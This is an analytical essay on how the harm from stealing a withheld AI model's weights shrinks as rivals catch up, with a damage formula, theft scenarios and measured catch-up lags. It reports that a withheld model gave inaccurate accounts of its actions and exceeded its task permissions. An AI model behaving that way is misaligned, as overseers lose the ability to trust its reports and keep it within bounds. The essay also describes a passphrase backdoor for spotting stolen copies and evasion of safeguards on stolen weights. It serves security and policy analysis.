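# How the damage from stealing a withheld AI model changes as rivals catch up

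## What does a thief gain from the weights of an unreleased model?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up a working model, so anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually sell access to their best models over the internet and keep the weights on servers they control. Sometimes a company withholds a model, meaning that it finishes the model but gives the public no access to it. The company then has to guard the weights against theft for as long as it withholds the model (the hold).

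The damage from stealing a withheld model may depend a good deal on when the theft happens. During the hold, rivals can train their own models, research ideas spread, and other people discover the same methods. A model that has no equal at the start could be unremarkable by the end. If so, a long hold might need less security in its later years than in its first months. Whether that is right depends partly on what the thief gets.

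### Withheld models and pauses

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model had behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that people had expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης λόγω ανησυχιών*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, OpenAI will now concentrate on the safety of later models, which it expects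 to be more capable still. That plan does not commit the company to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, so it may never do so.

The other example is an internal model that OpenAI has tried out on mathematics. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, which the model had produced in an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen more, and that about 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model was still unreleased on 31 October, when Resident's *The Day Artificial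 Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) appeared. The practice goes back at least to July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had earned 35 of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports.

A company that withholds a model from the public will often want to keep using it, and weights in regular use are harder to secure than weights in storage. OpenAI, for example, ran the mathematics model on thousands of problems, so the weights must have been on working machines.

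A company may withhold a single model, or the hold may come with a wider halt to development. That halt can be a unilateral pause, in which one developer or country stops while its rivals carry on, or a coordinated pause, in which the main rivals have all agreed to stop or slow down. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was narrower than either, since the company turned to later models. Rai noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower development earlier that month, but those calls were not an agreement. Rivals who carry on will probably match the withheld model eventually, and a stolen copy is then worth less to them, while rivals who have stopped may have no other quick way to get an equivalent model.

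### What a copy provides

Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing, a very large body of data, and staff who know the methods. The result is a set of weights, stored in one or more files that total some terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of the time. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense, along with the research and data collection behind the model.

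Nevo and colleagues name only two things the thief still needs. One is computing power to run the model, which they put at a cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The other is the model's architecture, the structure its designers fix before training, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights.

A thief who wants the model at full strength probably needs more than this list includes. Running costs depend heavily on the task. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of the October results came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, and that the average result took computing equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product that OpenAI sells. OpenAI's earlier attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question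 about the equations of fluid flow, took a large swarm of agents and reportedly millions of dollars in computing. A thief with the same weights and a small budget could perhaps have produced many of the ordinary results, but would have struggled to mount the Navier–Stokes attempt.

Stealing the weights doesn't give a thief the software around the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the 2024 report, lists several kinds of know-how that developers apply after training. Some make a model faster and cheaper to run. Others improve its answers, for instance through "scaffolding", the programs that feed a model its tasks and let it use tools. Much of this know-how is in code, documents and people's heads, so a thief has to rebuild it or steal it separately. The developer can also keep correcting faults and training the model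 further, while the stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft unless the thief has people who can improve it.

### What the thief can do with it

Most obviously, a thief gains the use of the model's abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe stolen weights as an immediate, deployable capability, because the holder can run and adapt the model without further research. The holder can also use it to cause harm. A company that sells access can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what customers ask, and cut off those who abuse the service. Someone running a private copy can avoid all of these controls, and Nevo and colleagues thought misuse without restrictions or monitoring "eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights. A thief who took GPT-6.1 Astra would also get a model that its developer could not reliably keep within its permissions, though the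 thief might care less about that than the developer did.

What a thief gains depends heavily on whether the model is on sale. Anyone can pay to use most of a released model's abilities, so stealing its weights mainly frees the thief from the owner's controls. Stealing a withheld model gives the thief the abilities themselves. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it this way.

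A stolen copy can also help the thief develop its own next model faster. A capable model can write code, help with experiments and produce training data. The thief can train another model on the stolen model's outputs, a technique called distillation, or train the stolen weights further. Only a thief who has, or can get, a laboratory with chips and engineers can benefit this way, so a criminal gang might do a lot of damage with a stolen model without getting any closer to building its own.

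A thief learns less from the weights about how the developer built the model. The weights reveal the architecture, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that they can also reveal some of the innovations that went into the model. But they are a poor record of how the developer cleaned the data, which experiments failed, or in what order the training stages ran. The same researchers think that a stolen method can in some respects be more valuable than any single model, because the thief can apply it to every later generation. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model towards answers that people prefer. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards.

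### RAND's security levels

RAND grades the security of model weights by the attackers it should stop. A system at security level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs, and one at SL2 can likely thwart most professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts of moderate effort. SL3 is for criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, including those of the top cyber powers, which can run more than 100 such operations a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority, and is defined as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues considered SL5 impossible for the time being and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. In May 2026 the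 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* set out a first batch of requirements for that level, limited to those that a developer must plan years ahead, such as building facilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted all five of RAND's definitions unchanged in July 2026. The scale does not specify which level a particular model should have.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

Many fears about losing the newest weights are about helping a thief build the next model sooner. The argument is roughly that if the best model speeds up research on its successor, its developer's lead grows for as long as nobody else has a similar model. A rival who steals the weights gets the same speedup within hours, and the owner cannot take the copy back.

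*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes such a theft in detail. It is a story about an imagined future, but it is intended as a forecast and draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. OpenBrain withholds it from the public, citing its dangers, and uses it for research. In February Chinese intelligence steals the weights from OpenBrain, whose security has reached SL3, a level not designed to stop a state.

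In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the rest from more computing. Tripling only the algorithmic half would therefore roughly double overall progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Without the theft, DeepCent would face a competitor moving at up to twice the ordinary speed, and its six-month lag would widen. Stealing Agent-2 gives DeepCent a chance of keeping up, but it has fewer chips, so it can run fewer copies of the model, and it first has to scramble to get the model running efficiently. Russia tries to steal Agent-2 in the same month and fails. Its spies regularly obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but these are of little use to Russia because it has no notable AI project of its own.

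The tripling is an estimate about models that did not exist when the scenario was published, and the scenario gives a plausible range for progress during 2027 of up to about five times slower or faster than it describes. If AI speeds up research by much less, a thief gains correspondingly less from using the model for research. Another scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, on the AI Futures blog, also has the Chinese state steal Agent-2, but it borrows the same companies and models, so it adds little independent support. If a model does greatly speed up research, it is worth a great deal to a rival who is behind and has the chips to run it, and that conditional claim does not depend on a forecast.

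The scenario also describes a race, in which stolen weights are soon outdated. By March 2027, a month after the theft, OpenBrain has used Agent-2 to build Agent-3, and the model DeepCent stole is no longer the best in the world. Before the theft, China's leaders had debated whether to steal Agent-1 at once or wait for something better. They knew that they might get only one chance and that OpenBrain's security might improve in the meantime. Waiting made some sense because OpenBrain's models kept getting better.

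This reasoning changes if a developer withholds a single model for a long time. Suppose OpenBrain had finished Agent-2, stopped development and kept the weights on its servers for two years. In the blog's scenario, OpenBrain is about a month ahead of its American competitors in AI research capability and over six months ahead of DeepCent. If leads of that size are even roughly realistic, and the other companies had kept working, each would have matched Agent-2 long before the two years ended. DeepCent would then gain little for its own research by stealing the weights at the end of that period.

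But the example assumes a unilateral pause and a thief whose laboratory was catching up anyway. If the rivals had paused too, Agent-2 might still be ahead of any model they owned. A gang that wants a model skilled at hacking, and was never going to train one, might find an old model good enough. Does stealing the same model do less damage two years into a hold than in the first month, and if so, for which thieves and by how much?

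## How can the damage from theft be calculated over time?

The damage from stealing a withheld model has two parts, only one of which shrinks as rivals catch up. A short formula can separate them. The numbers used here are illustrative, because nobody has measured most of these quantities, but working through them shows which quantities matter most.

### The damage from one theft

Suppose a developer finishes a model in month 0 and withholds it. The catch-up date, T, is the month in which a given rival would match the model without stealing it. If that rival steals the weights in month s, it has the model T − s months early. This is the thief's head start. The damage from the theft is then

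D(s) = d × max(0, T − s) + R

where d is the damage per month of head start and R is the residual damage, meaning the harm that a theft would still do after the leading rivals have matched the model. The "max" stops the head start from going below zero once the rival has caught up.

If d = 1, T = 12 and R = 0, a theft on the first day does 12 units of damage, a theft in month 6 does 6, and a theft in month 12 or later does none. If R is 2 instead, the same thefts do 14, 8 and 2 units. A unit is the harm that one month of head start causes. Converting units into money or lives would take a separate estimate, and people who disagree about how dangerous AI is would disagree about that estimate by a very large factor.

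The first part of the formula assumes that a model's value depends on what others have. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) similarly assumes that a model loses commercial value when a competitor advances, even if the model's weights have not changed. This is a premise of an economic theory, not a finding. It seems reasonable for a rival laboratory, which has little use for a copy of something it can already make, but much less reasonable for a criminal, whose victims are no safer because two other companies own equally good models. The formula needs R to account for this difference.

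American courts face a similar problem when they set damages for stolen trade secrets under the head start rule. LexBlog describes two readings of the rule, and some decisions cite both. The first ends the head start when the secret stops being secret, while the second can extend it by the time a competitor would need to turn the secret into a useful product. The catch-up date follows the second reading, because a rival who has just learned how to build a model still has to find the chips and train it. If the methods leak in month 6 and the rival needs six more months to use them, T is 12.

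### Expected loss over a hold

A developer doesn't know when a theft will happen, or whether one will. The usual way to handle this is with a hazard, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines as the chance per month that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The paper applies hazards to AI catastrophes, but they work equally well for theft. A hazard of 1% a month comes to about 11% over a year, slightly less than 12% because each month's 1% applies only if the theft hasn't already happened.

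The calculations below use a theft hazard, h, of 2% a month. There is no good way to check this figure against experience. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, though other security breaches at leading AI companies were known. The absence of known cases is some evidence for a low hazard, but past attackers may have had less reason to try, and some may have succeeded without the public learning of it.

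A catch-up time of 12 months is slightly better supported. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States but would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Catching up would take longer than the current gap because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American research, and there would be less and less left to borrow after a halt. In Gan's mathematical model of this effect, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, but Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's estimates, so it is not independent support for them. If only one American company stopped, its domestic competitors would presumably catch up sooner.

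To find the expected loss, multiply the damage from a theft at each moment by the chance that the theft happens then, and add up the results. The chance that the weights are still safe in month s is e^(−hs), so the chance of a theft in a short interval ds is h × e^(−hs) × ds. With R = 0, a theft after month T adds nothing, and for any hold of at least T months the sum comes to

expected loss = d × [T − (1 − e^(−hT)) / h]

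The second term in the brackets is the average number of months, out of the first T, that the weights stay safe. With h = 2% and T = 12, it is 10.67 months, so a thief has the model for an average of 1.33 months before the catch-up date. The expected loss is therefore 1.33 units.

The chance that someone has stolen the weights rises from 21% by month 12 to 70% by month 60. The expected loss stays at 1.33 units over that period because, under these assumptions, a theft after month 12 does no damage. About three quarters of the loss comes from thefts in the first six months. If the damage never fell from its starting value of 12 units, the expected loss would rise from 2.6 units to 8.4 over the same period.

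| Case (d = 1, h = 2% a month) | Expected loss by month 12 | Expected loss by month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 12, R = 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| T = 12, R = 2 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| Damage stays at 12 units | 2.56 | 8.39 |
| T = 60, R = 0 | 11.6 | 25.1 |

The residual, R, adds up over a long hold, even though it is only 2 units compared with an initial 12. After month 12 it is the only part still growing, and by month 60 it accounts for 1.40 of the 2.73 units, or just over half. Anyone who expects a hold to last for years therefore needs to estimate R, even if it is too small to matter much in the first few months.

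The expected loss depends more on the catch-up time than on the hazard. When T is short, the loss is roughly half of d × h × T². Halving the hazard to 1% a month cuts the loss from 1.33 units to 0.69. Halving the catch-up time to 6 months instead cuts it to 0.35, about a quarter of its original value, because there is less time for a theft to happen and each theft saves the thief less. Raising T from 12 to 60 months increases the expected loss to 25 units, almost nineteen times as much. An error in estimating how fast rivals move could easily outweigh a large improvement in security.

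### When nobody knows the catch-up date

The developer in this example knows that its rival will catch up in month 12, but a real developer would have to guess. Suppose a rival that has not yet matched the model has about an 8% chance of doing so each month. The time to catch up then follows an exponential distribution. It still averages about 12 months, but the rival might succeed in the second month or the fortieth.

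Although the average catch-up time is unchanged, this uncertainty raises the expected loss over a long hold from 1.33 units to 2.32, because a very slow rival adds more to the loss than a very fast one takes away.

It also gives two different values for the head start a thief would gain in month 12. Calculated at the start of the hold, the expected head start for that month is 4.4 months. But if month 12 arrives and the developer sees that the rival still has no equal model, the expected head start is 12 months, the same as for a theft on the first day.

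Both figures are right. In month 0, the developer has to average over two possibilities for month 12. There is a 63% chance that the rival will have caught up, leaving no head start, and a 37% chance that it won't have, leaving an average head start of another 12 months. The average over both possibilities is 0.37 × 12, or 4.4 months. By month 12, the developer knows whether the rival has caught up and can replace the 4.4-month forecast with either zero or an average of 12 months.

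A decision made in month 12 should use what the developer knows in month 12. Suppose relaxing security for a year would save the developer the equivalent of one unit of damage but double the theft hazard to 4% a month. If the weights are still safe and the rival has not caught up, relaxing adds about 1.36 units of expected loss over the year, which is more than it saves. Someone using the original forecast would count only 37% of that loss, or 0.50 units, and would relax security. If the rival has caught up and R is zero, relaxing adds no expected loss.

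The forecast is the right figure for choices the developer must make at the start and can't easily change, such as whether to begin a hold at all or how much money to set aside for guarding the weights in later years. Even then, the developer can plan to respond to events. Lowering security once the rival has an equal model is a better rule than lowering it after a year, because after a year the model may still be far ahead.

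The expected head start stays at 12 months only under the strong assumption that the catch-up date follows an exponential distribution, so that a year of failure doesn't change how much longer the rival is expected to need. If the date is instead equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 24 months, a developer who sees no match by month 12 should expect a remaining head start of 6 months. This might describe a rival whose training run is already under way and must finish soon.

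The expected head start can also grow. Suppose the developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be fast, taking 6 months on average, or slow, taking 18, with an exponential distribution in each case. The average is again 12 months. But a fast rival would probably have finished within a year, so if a year passes without a match, the rival is about 79% likely to be slow, and the expected head start rises to 15.5 months. I would not put much weight on these particular figures, but the general point seems sound, and it means that the length of the hold is a poor substitute for knowing how far the rival has got.

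The developer may not know whether a rival has caught up, because the rival can withhold its models too. Suppose the developer has a 50% chance of noticing a match. In the exponential example, seeing nothing by month 12 then leaves a 54% chance that the rival is still behind, and the expected remaining head start is about 6.5 months. Good information about rivals is useful because it moves this estimate towards 12 months if the rival is still behind, or towards zero if it has caught up.

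### What the formula leaves out

Possible thieves would take different amounts of time to catch up. In Gan's main example, the follower has less computing power than the leader and takes 12 months. A follower that is equally far behind but has as much computing power as the leader takes 4.4 months, even if it borrows nothing from the leader. The expected loss from theft by that follower would be only about 0.19 units. A small state or a company with few chips might take many years to catch up.

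Thieves who would take a long time to catch up can account for most of the expected loss. Suppose a rival with T = 12 has a theft hazard of 1.5% a month, and a second thief with T = 60 has a hazard of 0.5%. If each would steal its own copy and their damage adds up, the rival contributes 1.0 unit of expected loss over five years and the slower thief contributes 8.2, despite being a third as likely to steal the weights in any given month. This assumes that a month of head start does equal damage with either thief, which is doubtful because a thief who couldn't have trained the model may also struggle to run many copies of it. If the slower thief does a tenth as much damage per month, its contribution falls to 0.8 units, slightly below the rival's. A developer would therefore have to estimate T and d separately for each serious thief, not just when the leading rival will catch up.

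The damage per month, d, may also change with time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which the computing used to train leading models levels off at about the amount used for GPT-4, while the computing used to run them grows a hundredfold. The weights would then be worth only the training cost that a thief avoids, and this cost falls to about a quarter of its level each year as methods and chips improve. The thief would still have to pay to run the model, and running it at the scale of today's leading models would cost far more than training it. If damage started at 12 units and fell at that rate, a theft would do 6 units of damage in month 6, 3 in month 12 and 0.75 in month 24. The damage would never reach zero, and the expected loss by month 60 would be about 1.8 units instead of 1.33.

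But d could also rise. Gan describes an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress speeds up, and the second half of the distance takes only about the last three months. A month's head start near the end of such a period could be worth several months near the beginning. Some harms don't grow with the length of the head start. If a thief needs one week to carry out an attack that only the withheld model makes possible, a one-month head start is as bad as a twelve-month one.

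The formula also treats the withheld model as finished, but the expected loss can be much higher if the developer keeps improving it. Improvements delay the date when rivals catch up, and a later theft gets a better model. If the improvements push that date back by half a month each month, a 12-month head start takes two years to disappear, and the expected loss rises to about 2.5 units. If they push it back by a full month each month, the damage from a theft stays at 12 units for as long as the work continues, and the expected loss by month 60 is the 8.4 units in the table.

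A constant hazard leaves out the thief's choice of when to strike. The Chinese leaders in *AI 2027* had a reason to wait, because OpenBrain's models kept improving. But a rival who wants a finished model has reason to steal it early, while it is still far ahead. If the 21% chance of theft in the first year all fell in the first few days, the expected loss would be nearly 2.6 units, almost twice the figure for a constant hazard. A rival may also lose interest once it has an equally capable model of its own, and then the hazard would fall along with the damage.

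If the theft also speeds up the thief's work on later models, counting only the months until the thief would have matched the stolen model understates the damage. RAND warns that stolen algorithmic insights could let an adversary make years of progress in less time.

Undetected thefts may be the hardest omission to deal with. Their damage still counts in the expected loss, but the developer's later decisions may rest on a false belief that the weights are safe. If the hazard of theft is 2% a month and the developer can't detect a theft, it should put the chance that someone already has a copy at 21% by month 12 and 70% by month 60, even if it has seen no sign of one. Guarding the weights then prevents less damage than it appears to, though it can still keep them from a second thief.

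In a post on the forum LessWrong, Banerjee argues that a developer could easily recognise its own model if a state stole it and then published it or sold access to it. One method is to train the model beforehand to react in a particular way to a secret passphrase, which the developer can later try on the suspect copy. That wouldn't work if the thief kept the model on private machines and used it only for research. The thief might then seem to be catching up unusually fast, and the developer could mistake it for a rival that had drawn level independently and conclude that its own weights were no longer worth much protection.

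## How quickly do rivals match a frontier model?

The 12-month catch-up time in the last section came from estimates of how Chinese companies would fare if American ones halted. Direct measurements also exist, but only for models that companies have released or shown to outside testers. Most compare frontier models, the most capable of their day, with the best from a slower group of developers, and give lags of three to ten months. These figures probably understate the lag for a withheld model.

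### Open-weight models

Researchers usually compare closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, with open-weight ones. The strongest open-weight models now mostly come from Chinese companies, so the comparison also gives a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured the lag for each day from January to May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one score. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

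The scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the results. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This generous test gave an average lag of four months, which rose to six when they required the open model's score to be higher outright. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

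Even six months is probably too short an estimate of the catch-up time for a withheld model. Epoch AI measures the gap from when the frontier moves past the open model's level, but the catch-up time starts when the leader finishes its model. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150, and by the scores in Epoch AI's table, the frontier moved past that level when Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. Two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen 3.6 Max, scored just above 150 when they came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro but more than eight months after GPT-5. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-5 and Chinese developers had progressed at the same pace, the catch-up time would have been more than eight months. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer catch-up time. Epoch AI puts it at 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,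 which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Other measurements of the lag vary with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

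Public benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because their developers seem to tune them more aggressively to public tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because people who run private tests often rely on outside companies to host the open models, and a poor host can lower a model's score.

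### Hacking ability

A developer might withhold a model because of one dangerous ability, and rivals may catch up on that ability faster or slower than on an overall index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag for hacking. It used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a weakness in a website, and allowed models five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

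AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack in a long sequence of steps. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro did worse than that estimate implies, falling short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models in hacking. AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges.

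The institute warns against generalizing these results to other abilities. It also says they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. The lag shows no clear trend. It shortened on AISI's tests but grew slightly on Epoch AI's index, and the two measure different things over different periods.

### The leading companies

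A leading American company's closest rivals are other American companies, which tend to catch up sooner than open-weight developers. This was less true a few years ago. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, dates the significant advances over GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June. Llama-3-405B, the first open-weight model to match GPT-4's ability, came more than a year after GPT-4.

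Leads have since become much shorter. The dates and scores in Epoch AI's table show how soon another company matched or passed each of five leading models.

| Leading model | Released | First rival to score at least as high | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 weeks |
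| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 2 weeks |

GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about a quarter of a point, but the margin of error on each score is several points, so the exact order means little. Delays as short as two weeks are possible because these companies train their models in parallel, and whichever releases next often takes the lead. The delays still matter to a developer that withholds a model, because a rival whose own model is nearly finished has little to gain from stealing one. But the delays come from a period when the leading companies were close together, and a model far ahead of the others could take much longer to match.

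### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case because outside testers measured both it and its rivals while Anthropic kept it from the public. According to the model's system card, Anthropic gave its own staff the first early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's systems. On 7 April, Anthropic gave partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company had no plans to make this version generally available.

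The same month, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Its main test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. By then AISI had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

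In July, Kimi K3 became the first model headed for open-weight release to complete The Last Ones. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 July, 100 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that it succeeded once in 10 attempts. Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

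| Model | Result published | Completions in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that are close together. At 95% confidence, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. Two models that both succeed about 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions roughly a quarter of the time. The results therefore can't show whether GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview. A model that scores zero may still be able to complete the task, since one that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts about 35% of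 the time.

A single completion shows that a model can carry out the whole attack, at least on a network with no active defenders and with access already provided. An attacker may not need a high success rate. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. AISI estimates that a full attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46. But against a real company, failed attempts might alert the defenders.

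The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completions. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was just over five months older. The gap between Kimi K3 and the leading models was clearer on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious outcome is running code of the model's own choosing. The most capable models did this on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did it on none. AISI and CAISI call their assessment preliminary, but a difference of 20 to 0 is much harder to put down to luck than one of 3 to 1.

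### How a withheld model differs

The lag between release dates leaves out how long each company already had its model. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public heard of it, and OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before selling it. The true lag is the public lag plus the leader's delay, minus the rival's. If OpenAI's delay was two weeks, the public lag of 16 days becomes a true lag of about six weeks (16 + 42 − 14 = 44 days). If OpenAI also waited six weeks, the true lag is 16 days. The calculation is rough because the models kept changing before release.

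A lead can also be hidden when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that their results don't show which is better. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest narrow tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 managed five of the six, so the results gave little indication of which model was better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that saturation was one reason some people thought the two models were equal. Another was that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5.

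Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into a single index. The April version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). GPT-5.5 was therefore around four months behind Mythos Preview at the pace of the old trend, even though it came out 16 days later and AISI had reported that both models completed 3 of 10 attempts.

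The benchmarks in this index mostly measure how well a model exploits flaws that someone has already found. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding new ones. The companies with access reported many more flaws, but they had also received up to $100 million in credits to look for them. The startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The lead maintainer of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than earlier tools had. A thief might therefore have gained a long head start in exploiting flaws but a much shorter one in finding them.

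Developers may be most likely to withhold the models that are furthest ahead. The average lag comes mostly from ordinary releases, so it will underestimate how long rivals need to match such a model. If a follower trails the trend by 4 to 7 months, as AISI's figures imply, and the withheld model is 7 months ahead of the trend, the follower would need 11 to 14 months to match it. With Epoch AI's interval of 3 to 13 months, the range becomes 10 to 20 months. The follower would need less time if the whole field has started to move faster, and AISI couldn't tell in May whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were isolated jumps or part of a new trend.

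Anthropic's forecast was a little shorter. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), the company said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic has an interest in presenting the threat as close, since the programme asks organisations to prepare for it. But the forecast is at least about a withheld model, which is the case that matters here.

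### Computing power

All of these lags are from the recent past, and future lags could be longer if progress comes to depend more on chips, electricity and money. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the leading American companies can spend far more on training than most of their rivals.

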